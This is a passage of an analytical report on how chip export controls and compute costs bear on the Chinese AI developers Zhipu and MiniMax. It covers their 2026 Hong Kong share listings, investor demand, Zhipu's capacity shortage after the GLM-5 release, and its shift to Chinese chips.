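The speakers offered less support for the third step. It is plausible because researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, so they try many on small models and repeat the promising ones at a larger scale. Lin gave an example from Qwen's early work, when his team could not run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters and used one with 1.8 billion instead. For the same amount of training text, the smaller model needs about a quarter of the compute, so the team could run roughly four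 experiments instead of one, though some results might not hold for larger models.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It later forecast that this gap would grow to 12 months or more if it completely lost access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast was for an extreme case and concerned releases rather than discoveries, but it suggests that Moonshot doesn't believe efficiency alone could make up for the lost computing power.

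Yao's account of Chinese research is also relevant to whether a delay would grow. If Chinese teams can copy each proven method within months, using relatively few chips, a shortage might keep them a steady distance behind. The gap would widen only if American developers found new methods faster than Chinese developers could reproduce them, or hid their methods well enough to slow the copying. Tang's point about closed models matters here because a team that has to rediscover a method must run more experiments than one that can read how it works.

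A shortage could also weaken products without slowing research. Many models answer difficult questions better if they first generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning, and Lin discussed on the panel whether models could become smarter just by producing more tokens. Generating those extra tokens requires chips each time someone asks a question, so a developer short of chips may have to shorten the reasoning or slow the service, even if its researchers know how to do better. The speakers did not connect this to the chip shortage, but the connection makes the fourth step less dependent on the third.

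Yao gave useful evidence on the last step while discussing a different subject, how business and consumer products differ. He imagined a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine of them right and a weaker one gets five, so the employer has to spend time and money fixing the other five. He argued that companies will therefore pay extra for the best model, especially for programming. In consumer apps, the number of daily users often does not rise with the model's intelligence and sometimes falls.

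On this reasoning, weaker models should hurt Zhipu more than MiniMax. Zhipu sells mostly to institutions, and Tang told the panel that the company had decided in early 2025 to concentrate on coding. MiniMax earns most of its revenue from consumer apps, and people who enjoy talking to invented characters may not care whether another model is better at mathematics.

Where the two companies sell their models has the opposite effect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, where Zhipu earns most of its revenue, so its customers mainly choose among Chinese developers that are also short of good chips. Zhipu might lose little business at home by falling further behind American developers, as long as it kept up with Alibaba and other Chinese rivals. MiniMax earns over 70% of its revenue outside China, where customers can easily switch to an American product. The speakers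 did not discuss either company's sales in this way, and their general remarks do not show which of the two effects is larger.

### The analysts' warning about costs

Financial analysts were also concerned that if controls make computing power expensive, a developer may lose money even with excellent models. Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum told AFP that the challenge included "the high cost of computing under sanctions". Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the consultancy Omdia, said developers using Chinese chips needed two to four times as much computing power to train their models.

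Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, told AFP that both companies were spending cash faster than they could build lasting revenue. In an earlier AFP report carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA, he said they would become profitable only if computing costs fell significantly and demand grew enough to spread those costs over many more customers. The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* cited analysts who said Zhipu's shares rose less on their first day than Chinese chipmakers' shares had, because AI software companies face disadvantages such as limited access to advanced chips, fierce competition and pressure on prices.

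The two companies' accounts support this warning more directly than they support the one about slower discovery. Both companies were spending several times their revenue on research, much of it on compute. Investors could therefore see that the price of compute mattered without knowing whether the gap with American models was growing.

Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, was more reassuring on the day of the listing, telling Bloomberg Television that the computing costs of developing AI were "gradually decreasing". Frost & Sullivan also expected the price of a unit of computing power to fall. Even if they are right, Zhao's worry could still be justified, because a developer that needs three times as much compute at half the price spends 50% more. Chinese developers could also keep paying more than American ones while prices fell for everyone. Profits depend on whether revenue grows faster than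 the total bill, which Liu's remark did not cover.

### Lin's case for efficiency under scarcity

Lin thought that scarcity had some benefits for innovation. Poor laboratories, he said, have to design their algorithms together with the systems that run them, and so get more out of each chip. Rich laboratories have little reason to economise because they can waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless.

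Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, described two such improvements in his talk at the summit. His team had doubled "token efficiency" by using Muon, an optimizer, which is a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. This meant a model could learn about as much from half the text, which roughly halves the compute needed to train it. Moonshot had also developed a new architecture, Kimi Linear, which changes how a model relates each word to those before it. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Kimi Linear ran six to ten times faster than the standard method and performed better on long tasks.

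Halving the compute needed for training would turn a tenfold disadvantage into a fivefold one if American developers made no similar improvement. But they can often adopt the same methods, particularly when Chinese teams publish them, and apply them to many more chips. American developers also have more reason to economise than Lin's contrast implies, since he himself called the shortage of infrastructure a global bottleneck. Efficiency helps Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, but it narrows the gap only if they improve faster than their rivals. Lin evidently did not expect greater efficiency to be enough, since he still put the odds of China leading at 20%.

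He saw a further opportunity in designing chips and models together. A chip designed for one kind of model can run it with less waste, but the designers have to commit to that kind of model years in advance. In 2021, he recalled, colleagues on Alibaba's chip team asked him what models would look like in three years, because a new chip takes about that long to produce. He did not dare to predict. Models in 2026 still used the same basic architecture, the transformer, and he regretted not having pushed harder.

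Liu and Osawa reported that Zhipu later considered the same idea. Going by the three years Lin mentioned, its own chip would come too late to ease a shortage in 2026. Zhipu would also need a manufacturer, and Yao had named production capacity as one of China's main bottlenecks. A better design could get more work out of each chip but would not increase the number Chinese factories could make.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a collection of observations from that year's World AI Conference, partly supports Lin's more hopeful view. It concludes that the limits on compute were real but that China's AI industry was adapting to them. An industry can adapt well enough to stay in business and still fall further behind, and Lin seemed comfortable with that possibility. When the moderator asked whether he was afraid of the widening compute gap, he said he cared more about solving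 real problems than about rankings and could accept not being the best in the world.

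## Why investors bought the shares anyway

Investors ordered far more shares in Zhipu and MiniMax than the companies were selling, even though the shortage of chips was already public. Both companies had warned about their supply of computing power, and Zhipu had been on the US Entity List for almost a year. Some investors thought the companies would grow quickly enough to justify the risk. Many others probably applied without any view on chips, because new shares in Hong Kong had been rising on their first day and brokers would lend most of the money to apply for them.

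### Orders, cornerstone investors and first-day gains

Zhipu's share allotment announcement, *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), reported 204,871 valid applications from the Hong Kong public, for a total of 1,159 times the shares initially set aside for them. The equivalent figure for MiniMax was more than 1,830 times, according to Yu's *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*. About 420,000 people applied for MiniMax shares, according to market sources cited in Caixin's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026).

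Institutions also ordered about 15 times the shares initially available to them at Zhipu and more than 35 times at MiniMax. PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO* reported over 460 institutional bids for MiniMax. The buyers included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the manager of Norway's oil fund.

Cornerstone investors had committed to buy much of each offering before these orders came in. Such investors agree in advance to buy a fixed amount and not to sell during a set period, called a lock-up. Eleven of them bought 69% of Zhipu's offering for HK$2.98 billion, with a lock-up until 7 July 2026. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, said they included Beijing state capital and large insurance funds. MiniMax's 14 cornerstone investors, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, bought more than half the shares in its offering.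 They invested HK$2.72 billion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*.

Some cornerstone investors already had a financial interest in the companies, directly or through associates. Zhipu disclosed that JSC International, a fund that bought 32% of its entire offering, was a close associate of an existing shareholder, as were two smaller cornerstone investors. Together, the three supplied about half of the cornerstone money. Alibaba was already a major investor in MiniMax and sold it computing power. Such buyers probably understood the supply of chips better than most, but a failed listing would also have damaged the stakes that they or their associates already held.

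Zhipu's shares briefly fell below the HK$116.20 offer price on 8 January before closing at HK$131.50, a gain of 13.2%. MiniMax's shares closed the next day at about HK$345, 109% above their offer price. Very few Zhipu shares could be traded, because existing shareholders and cornerstone investors held 97% of the company and could not yet sell. Zhipu warned that even small trades might move the price sharply.

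### Why the retail orders overstate demand

The figure of 1,159 compares orders with the 1,871,000 shares Zhipu initially set aside for the public, only 5% of the offering. Under the listing terms, shares moved from institutions to the public once applications passed 50 times that number, raising the public's portion to 20%. Demand was about 290 times the number of shares the public finally received. MiniMax's public portion also started at 5%, according to its offering notice on HKEXnews.

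Applicants also ordered far more shares than they wanted, because large orders were filled only in small part. The public ordered about 2.17 billion Zhipu shares, worth HK$252 billion, although the whole company had only 440 million. According to Zhipu's allotment table, the 291 applicants who ordered the maximum of 935,500 shares, worth HK$109 million, received 1,300 each, worth HK$151,000. Someone who wanted HK$151,000 of shares therefore had to order about 720 times as much. The largest 7% of applicants placed three-quarters of the orders by volume. Of the 92,859 people who ordered the minimum of 100 shares, only one in 20 received any.

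Brokers lend applicants most of the HK$109 million. Since March 2025, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required a deposit of at least 10% (China Daily, 2025), so an applicant can borrow up to 90%. The regulator set this minimum after finding that some brokers had accepted orders their clients could not afford. The Standard's *Cap on IPO margin loans revived to ease demand* described offers of up to 200 times financing before the cap.

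Borrowing was just as important in MiniMax's listing. KrASIA reported HK$253.3 billion in orders placed with broker loans. The public ordered 1,830 times the shares available to it, worth about HK$383 billion, so around two-thirds of the orders by value used borrowed money. Applicants are refunded within days for any shares they don't receive, which keeps the cost of a large order low.

The performance of recent Hong Kong listings made applying for shares attractive. Hong Kong changed its allotment rules in August 2025 to give institutions more of each offering. Only one of the first 17 companies to list afterwards fell below its offer price on the first day, according to The Young Reporter's *IPO regulation reform in the hot market burns winning spaces* (2026). The average profit on the smallest allotment rose from about HK$1,050 to HK$4,217. Investors who planned to sell on the first day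 did not need to consider how Zhipu would obtain chips in 2027.

Companies with no connection to AI models drew even higher subscription ratios. The public ordered over 5,700 times the shares set aside for it in Bloks, a toymaker. The Standard's *Hong Kong IPOs see strong demand* reports that public orders for Hebei Haiwei, a little-known maker of electronic materials, reached about 5,431 times the shares available and totalled HK$241.5 billion. That is almost as much as the public offered for Zhipu.

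The institutional orders are better evidence of confidence in the companies, although institutions also ask for extra shares when they expect to receive only part of an order. The cornerstone purchases are the best evidence, because those investors received everything they had agreed to buy and could not sell for months.

### The reasons for buying

Growth was the simplest reason. Zhipu's revenue rose 325% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while MiniMax's went from nothing in 2022 to US$30.5 million in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. Zhipu's first-half rate made its growth look stronger than it was, because revenue started from only about RMB45 million. Its revenue still grew 132% over the whole of 2025, according to Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026), which implies that second-half sales roughly doubled from a year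 earlier.

Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions* quotes a report by two HSBC analysts, Liu Yiran and Zhang Heng, who cited the two companies' sales as evidence of strong demand. They expected Chinese businesses to begin shifting their spending from models and computing power to applications in 2026, which should help developers earn money sooner. This forecast concerned demand rather than chip supply, the subject of the warnings. Every application needs inference, so if HSBC was right, a developer would need more chips to collect the extra revenue, unless its customers supplied their own hardware, as many of Zhipu's did.

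Investors who wanted shares in an AI developer had little else to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, and China's other leading models mostly belonged to groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose share prices depend largely on shopping, games and advertising. An executive at Fosun Asset Management made this point in Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026). But scarcity can push up a share price without making the company more valuable, and it lasts only until competitors list. Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian told Yu that some money may also have come from investors worried about an AI bubble in the United States.

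MiniMax argued that its costs were low. Its co-founder Yun Yeyi said the company had spent only about US$500 million, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). That total, for the company's entire history, is less than the US$619 million it had just raised in the share sale. The figure probably covers research alone, because MiniMax's operating expenses in 2024 and its research spending in the first nine months of 2025 already add up to US$470 million, which would leave only about US$30 million for everything else since 2022.

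MiniMax's small bill may mean that its engineers were unusually efficient, or that it could not get or afford more chips. Investors preferred the first explanation and had some support for it. *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers* (Cha) quotes Bernstein analysts, who wrote that the market was starting to recognise that Chinese AI was only months behind the global leaders. If so, MiniMax had come close to those leaders on a tiny fraction of their budgets.

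Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, presented low prices as part of the company's appeal. Its coding assistant cost as little as 20 yuan a month, about one-seventh of what Anthropic charged for Claude. By late 2025 the assistant had 150,000 paying developers and was bringing in more than 100 million yuan a year. Liu expected foreign customers to notice the price difference and American companies to cut their prices eventually.

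This plan needs cheap computing power because every new subscriber uses more of it. Liu's remark that computing costs were gradually falling was therefore central to the case for Zhipu, though he gave no figure. If costs fell more slowly than prices, each new customer would add to the losses. But in April, The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026) reported that Zhipu had raised prices for developers and still saw demand boom.

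Cheap electricity was another advantage often credited to China, including by Tencent's Yao Shunyu. But it saves little for a developer that rents its chips. An advanced Nvidia GPU uses roughly one kilowatt, including cooling, which costs eight cents an hour at eight US cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting the chip cost around two dollars an hour in 2025, so halving the price of electricity would lower the total by about 2%. The saving is larger with less efficient Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work. Plentiful power also lets China build data centres faster, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

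State support gave Zhipu in particular some protection. Several local government funds owned shares in it, and Cha reported that this backing had helped it win contracts from state-owned companies, which prefer AI systems built on their own premises. Zhipu was also selling "sovereign AI", national systems that governments control themselves, to countries in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Governments that want to avoid depending on American suppliers may not mind that the US has blacklisted Zhipu.

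Beijing was also supporting Chinese chipmakers, whose interests sometimes conflict with those of model developers. Chipmakers benefit when the government steers developers towards Chinese chips, but developers want to use the best chips they can find, including Nvidia's. Global Finance's *Moore Threads Goes Public As Chipmaker IPOs Surge* reported that Beijing was considering an approval system for Nvidia's H200 that would favour domestic chips, even though Moore Threads' latest processor had only about a tenth of the H200's performance.

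None of these arguments depended on the companies making a profit in the next few years. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told AFP that profitability was "not the primary focus" for such companies. He thought investors were betting on which firm or country would win market share and stay ahead technically.

On that view, the shares could be a reasonable bet even if the buyer would probably lose money. Zhipu was worth US$6.6 billion at its offer price, while OpenAI was worth about US$500 billion. A one-in-19 chance of Zhipu becoming a quarter as valuable as OpenAI would have been enough to justify the price, ignoring the years of waiting and any new shares Zhipu issued in the meantime. An investor could also spread the risk by buying shares in both companies.

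The same arithmetic makes chips more important to the buyers' case, because most of the value comes from the unlikely outcome in which the company becomes one of the world's leading developers. That outcome also needs the most computing power. A shortage could remove much of the reason for paying US$6.6 billion even if it left Zhipu's business with Chinese banks unharmed. If export controls cut the odds of Zhipu becoming a leading developer from one in 19 to one in 38, they would halve the value of the bet.

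### Investors who held back

Some institutions decided not to buy Zhipu's shares because of the price, according to Caixin's *Three Tech IPOs Debut in Hong Kong With Mixed Performances* (2026). The shares gained only about 6% in the grey market, where investors trade informally before a listing.

The shares were expensive by ordinary standards. The offer prices valued Zhipu at about 64 times its 2025 revenue and MiniMax at about 82 times. Analysts who liked the shares disagreed on how to value them. Soochow Securities valued Zhipu at 30 times its expected 2026 sales, or around HK$51 billion, which was close to the offer price. Douglas Kim, who publishes on the research site Smartkarma, used a multiple of 100 and got HK$223 a share, or about HK$98 billion. Citic Securities valued MiniMax at HK$53 billion, also close to its offer price. Within days of listing, both companies traded far above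 the Soochow and Citic estimates.

Chu Yen-Min, chairman of KGI Investment Advisory, thought the lack of an agreed method was a danger in itself. In Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026), Chu also warned that technical progress could quickly make companies that only develop models obsolete. Xu Yang of Tiger Brokers said low survival rates and cross-border regulation could cause a later fall.

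Poe Zhao, the newsletter writer who doubted that either company would soon be profitable, told AFP that there was a bubble. In the report, carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS, he distinguished a bubble from "bubble risk" and stressed that the companies did need a lot of capital. The consultant Shengyun Lu noted that early investors were looking for an exit, though Zhipu's existing shareholders had to wait a year before selling.

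Yang Zhilin, the founder of competitor Moonshot, argued in a letter to staff on 31 December that raising money from private investors was still more efficient than going public, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Moonshot had just raised more than US$500 million privately, almost as much as Zhipu raised in its share sale.

Most of these objections were about price and competition. An investor who thought 64 times revenue was too high a price could reject Zhipu's shares without deciding whether export controls would hold the company back.

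### Did investors prefer chipmakers?

Several Chinese chip designers listed within weeks of Zhipu and MiniMax, and shares in some rose far more on their first day. One explanation is that American export controls send Chinese chipmakers customers who can no longer buy enough from Nvidia, but raise costs for AI developers, who have to pay for whatever chips remain. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told Cha that investors found it easier to estimate the market for Chinese hardware and to see government support for it.

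| Company | Business | Exchange | First day | First-day gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Chips | Shanghai | 5 December 2025 | 425% |
| MetaX | Chips | Shanghai | Mid-December 2025 | 693% |
| Biren | Chips | Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | 76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Chips | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | 8.4% |
| Zhipu | Models | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | 13.2% |
| MiniMax | Models | Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 | 109% |

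Chinese chipmakers' sales support the idea that export controls create customers for them. Caixin reported that Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold in 2025, helped by orders from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Moore Threads' revenue grew 147% in the first half of 2026, according to *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Global Times, 2026). Zhipu told investors in March that it, too, was using more Chinese chips. But controls can also hurt chipmakers. The United States put Biren on a trade restriction list in 2023, which *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) called a major setback.

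The first-day gains are much weaker evidence, because the two largest came from Shanghai. New shares on mainland exchanges rose an average of 250% on their first day in 2025, partly because the authorities limited how many companies could list. In Hong Kong, offerings of US$700 million or more gained an average of nearly 23% between 2020 and 2025. Moore Threads would have risen a great deal in Shanghai even if investors had thought it a typical new listing.

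The pattern does not hold among the four Hong Kong listings. MiniMax rose more than Biren, and Zhipu rose more than Iluvatar on the same day. The chipmakers gained about 42% on average and the developers about 61%. Four companies are too few to show that investors preferred developers, but these gains don't suggest that they preferred chipmakers.

The timing is also evidence against export controls as the main explanation. On 8 December, three days after Moore Threads listed, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. If investors valued Chinese chipmakers mainly because their customers could not buy from Nvidia, the news should have hurt the shares. Instead, early buyers' gains on Moore Threads grew from fivefold on the first day to more than eightfold within a week, and MetaX rose 693% soon afterwards. Investors may have expected Beijing to block the H200, in which case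 customers' lack of access to Nvidia chips would still partly explain the gains.

Retail orders favoured chips a little more clearly. The public ordered over 2,300 times the shares initially set aside for it in the chipmaker Biren, compared with 1,159 times for Zhipu and 1,830 times for MiniMax. These ratios are comparable because *全球發售* (2025) states that Biren initially set aside 5% of its offering for the public, the same share as the other two. But Biren's sale came first, while Zhipu and MiniMax took applications in the same few days and competed for the same deposits.

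Pricing could explain some of the difference between the two developers' first-day gains. A first-day gain partly reflects how cheaply a company sold its shares, and some institutions had already judged Zhipu's too expensive. Yet both companies were worth about HK$50 billion at their offer prices, and MiniMax had less revenue.

Zhipu also had fewer potential buyers. It had barred American investors, probably because of US investment rules, while MiniMax sold shares to large American institutions. This may have been the most direct effect of US policy on the two listings, and it restricted investment rather than the supply of chips. The exclusion would have affected the offering more than the first day of trading, since American funds could consider buying Zhipu's shares once they traded publicly. The shares gained another 21% on their second day.

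## Did chip shortages hold back the companies' business?

Those who warned about Zhipu and MiniMax and those who bought their shares could agree that computing power was scarce but disagree about how scarcity would affect sales. Scarcity raises a developer's costs if it can always get more chips by paying more, and growth or better engineering may eventually cover those costs. But a developer has to turn customers away if it can't get more chips at a price it can afford. Zhipu began turning customers away 15 days after its listing. Both companies have since published results for 2025 and the first half of 2026, which can be used to check how much the shortage hurt them.

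### How a shortage reaches customers

A request to a language model occupies part of one or more chips until the answer is complete. Requests that arrive faster than the chips can handle them have to wait, and waits grow steeply as the chips approach full use. Suppose requests reach a single chip at random and take varying amounts of time, ten seconds on average. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait is 40 seconds when the chip is busy 80% of the time and 190 seconds when it is busy 95% of the time. A large service has thousands of chips and much shorter waits, but its waits also rise steeply near full use. A modest increase in traffic can therefore make a service that worked well one week work badly the next. The developer then has to ration the service, raise its prices or move chips from training.

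Coding assistants strain computing capacity more than most products because the model may read files, write code, run it and correct its mistakes many times for a single task. Developers often sell them by monthly subscription, so a heavy user costs more to serve without paying more. They also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests, and usually charge for each token.

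A chip shortage can even increase revenue for a while. If a developer can serve only 100 subscribers and 150 people are willing to pay 20 yuan, it might raise the price to 30 yuan. If 100 of them are still willing to pay, it earns 50% more from the same chips, though it misses out on whatever it could have earned with more chips. Revenue can therefore grow rapidly during a serious shortage, and rising prices are sometimes a better sign of a shortage than falling sales.

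### Zhipu's shortage in early 2026

Zhipu ran short of computing capacity before it released GLM-5. Its previous model, GLM-4.7, attracted so many programmers after its release in December 2025 that users ran into errors and delays at busy times. On 21 January 2026 Zhipu announced that it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its GLM Coding Plan by 80% from 23 January, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot! KNOWLEDGE ATLAS AI is in urgent need* (2026). It wanted to protect the service for existing subscribers. 1001rss' *Computing constraints force China's Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service* reported that Zhipu would also crack down on "malicious" use.

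Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February and raised the price of the Coding Plan by at least 30% the same day. Li and Cash reported for Reuters that existing subscribers kept their old price. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) put the increases at 30% to 60% for the plan and 67% to 100% for the API.

GLM-5 also needed more hardware than its predecessor. It has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion, and uses 40 billion of them for each token, up from 32 billion. Processing each token therefore takes 25% more computation, and each copy of the model takes up about twice as much memory. The extra computation alone meant that Zhipu's chips could process about a fifth fewer tokens with GLM-5.

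Traffic jumped within hours of GLM-5's release, and users faced queues, slow responses and stuttering. Zhipu expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times and still could not keep up with demand. On 16 February it publicly appealed for "computing power partners". It offered to open core technical interfaces to chipmakers so they could jointly adapt the model to their processors, and it asked companies with large pools of chips to help it serve users.

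The complaints continued, and on 21 February Zhipu apologised. Hsiao's *Z.ai apology over GLM-5 rollout highlights operational risks for AI firms* describes a backlash over billing, slowed service and the company's handling of upgrades. In a letter to users, reported in Zhong's *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan*, Zhipu admitted that it had explained its rules poorly, introduced GLM-5 too slowly and designed a bad upgrade process for existing users. It also said traffic had exceeded its expectations and it had not added capacity quickly enough.

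Access to GLM-5 depended on how much a subscriber paid. Max subscribers, who paid the most, had full access. Pro subscribers could face limits at peak hours, while Lite subscribers had to wait until after the Chinese New Year and would then get access gradually, at off-peak times. Zhipu offered refunds to affected Lite and Pro users, who had paid for a service it did not have the capacity to provide.

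Zhipu probably lost few customers to American rivals by raising its prices, because it could double its API price and still charge far less than they did. After the increase, GLM-5 cost US$1 per million input tokens and US$3.20 per million output tokens, according to *GLM-5*, a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost US$5 and US$25.

The restrictions seem to have lasted well beyond February. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says that the company made the Coding Plan available to all users in August, which suggests that it had limited sales in some form until then.

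### Export controls or sudden demand?

A sudden rise in demand would have caused trouble even without export controls. By the end of August, customers were sending more than 40 times as many tokens through Zhipu's platform as at the start of the year, and few companies could have arranged that much capacity in advance. American developers, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, also ration their services. OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in March 2025 because demand overwhelmed its GPUs, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions in August 2025. Zhipu blamed "persistent global supply constraints on compute". Zhipu's own mistakes, such as unclear rules, made users angrier than the shortage alone might have.

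The controls probably did more to prolong the shortage than to start it. An American developer with as many paying customers waiting could have tried to rent Nvidia chips from dozens of cloud companies. Zhipu was on the Entity List, and its known cloud suppliers were all Chinese. The chips it could add were mostly Chinese too, and its appeal to chipmakers shows that it needed their engineers as well as their hardware.

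MiniMax offers a rough comparison with Zhipu because it is not on the Entity List and has rented computing power from suppliers based in Singapore. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that its research spending rose 139% from a year earlier to US$297 million, mainly because it used more cloud services for training. Zhipu's rose 34% to US$317 million. MiniMax's faster growth may reflect easier access to rented chips, but it also started from a much lower base. Zhipu's sales to developers grew faster than MiniMax's, even though Zhipu was more heavily restricted. Its API revenue rose more than 28-fold to US$123 million, while MiniMax's revenue from developers and businesses rose eightfold to US$74 million.

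### What Chinese chips do to the cost of training

Lian Jye Su of Omdia, quoted by Wang, estimated that training on Chinese chips takes two to four times as much computing power. One possible reason is that a chip's rated speed is a maximum, which doesn't account for time spent idle. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and they often have to wait for data from memory or from each other. If weaker memory, connections or software halve the share of time a chip spends doing useful work, the developer needs twice as much rated computing power for the same run.

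Training GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters on 28.5 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per active parameter for each token. A chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second, like Nvidia's H200, might achieve 40% of that speed in practice. The run would then need about 4.8 million chip-hours, which would cost US$9.6 million at US$2 per chip-hour. If Chinese chips cost the same per unit of rated computing power, applying Su's estimate would raise the cost to between US$19 million and US$38 million.

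That is affordable for a company that spent US$317 million on research in six months. But most research spending goes on experiments, failed runs and later stages of training, and Su's multiple would apply to those too. If a share *s* of the work moves to Chinese chips and the multiple is *m*, the whole bill becomes 1 + *s*(*m* − 1) times the old one. Moving half of the work at a multiple of three doubles the bill. At that multiple, the developer would avoid an increase only if it could rent Chinese computing power for a third of the price.

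A developer that cannot rent more chips has to spend more time on training instead of more money. The GLM-5 run in the example takes 20 days on 10,000 chips, but between 40 and 80 days on 10,000 Chinese chips of the same rated speed. The researchers cannot use those chips for anything else during the run.

Zhipu has reduced its need for large training runs by getting more out of existing models. GLM-5.3, released in August, has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. Zhipu spent a month on additional post-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Zhipu reported that the new model completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 in the company's own coding test. Zhipu will still need a bigger run later, since it expects the next phase of growth to come from a new base model.

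### Serving customers with Chinese chips

Zhipu's progress with Chinese chips has been mainly in inference. CnTechPost reported that the company had adapted GLM-5 to processors from Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. By August Zhipu was serving customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It ran a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely on Chinese chips, the first time it had done so for a service with very heavy traffic.

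The main technical difficulty was memory. A model has to store information about everything in a conversation, and with a prompt of a million tokens, that information can exceed what a chip can hold or read quickly. Zhipu's engineers built software that, in effect, repeats some calculations instead of fetching stored results, and spreads data over more chips so that each holds less. Reading a long prompt requires mostly calculation, while writing the answer requires mostly fast memory, so Zhipu also runs these two stages on different groups of chips and can expand either group separately.

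Zhipu said these changes tripled the performance of the same hardware. It also said that the cost per token for coding had become comparable to that of "mainstream imported GPUs", but did not name the GPUs. Matching an older GPU that Chinese companies already own would be a much smaller achievement than matching Nvidia's latest. GLM-5.3-Flash was also an easy case, because only 18 billion of its parameters process each token, fewer than half as many as in GLM-5. Zhipu's claims don't contradict Su's estimate, which was about training.

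Zhipu's accounts do not yet show the full savings it described. It said the cost of processing a token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, while its average API price had doubled. In the second half of 2025, computing and other direct costs took about 78% of its cloud revenue, based on its published totals. If prices doubled and costs fell by 80% for the same mix of services, that share would drop to about 8%. The actual share in the first half of 2026 was 75%. Most of the savings may have come after June, when Zhipu put the large cluster to use. Some may also come from customers switching to smaller models, which earn less per token. The results for the second half of 2026 should show how much of the savings Zhipu keeps.

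### The report of a one-gigawatt centre

*Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reported in July that Zhipu had built a one-gigawatt computing centre using only Chinese chips, where it would train and run its models. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

If the report is accurate, Zhipu has far more capacity than it disclosed six weeks later. Even at two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips would use only a fifth of a gigawatt. The reported figure could be the power the site will eventually have, or the capacity of a centre that Zhipu shares with other users.

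Zhipu's accounts also make it unlikely that the company paid for such a centre itself by the end of June. A data centre of that size costs at least billions of dollars to build and fill with chips. Zhipu's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was RMB391 million (about US$58 million), which it said had risen mainly because it bought a business called Beijing Hongzuan. It had no outstanding commitments to buy capital assets, and its lease liabilities fell. Another company may have built the centre and charged Zhipu for using it, and those charges might not appear in any of these figures. On 31 August Zhipu still said it had no specific plans to buy major capital assets.

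Chang's sources also said that Zhipu had bought XCore Sigma, a software company that began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its products include compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular chip, and systems for running models on a mixture of chips from different makers. These would be useful to Zhipu because it cannot rely on one supplier, and chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads all need different software. Such software can ease a chip shortage only by getting more out of the chips Zhipu already has.

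### Raising money for infrastructure

Both companies raised much more in July than in January. Zhipu sold new shares at HK$1,588 each and raised about HK$31.4 billion for training, computing infrastructure and product development, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Zhipu needed cash because at the end of June it held RMB3.99 billion, enough to cover about a year of losses at the first-half rate, and its bank loans had more than tripled in six months to RMB2.22 billion.

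MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, said the money would speed up its spending on infrastructure and models. Roughly HK$9.5 billion came from 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, which increased the number of shares by 11%. The other HK$6.5 billion came from interest-free bonds due in 2027. Holders can exchange the bonds for shares at an initial price of HK$335, according to 卜 (2026) in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. If the share price stays below that, MiniMax will probably have to repay the full HK$6.5 billion, almost three times what it spent on research in the first half of 2026.

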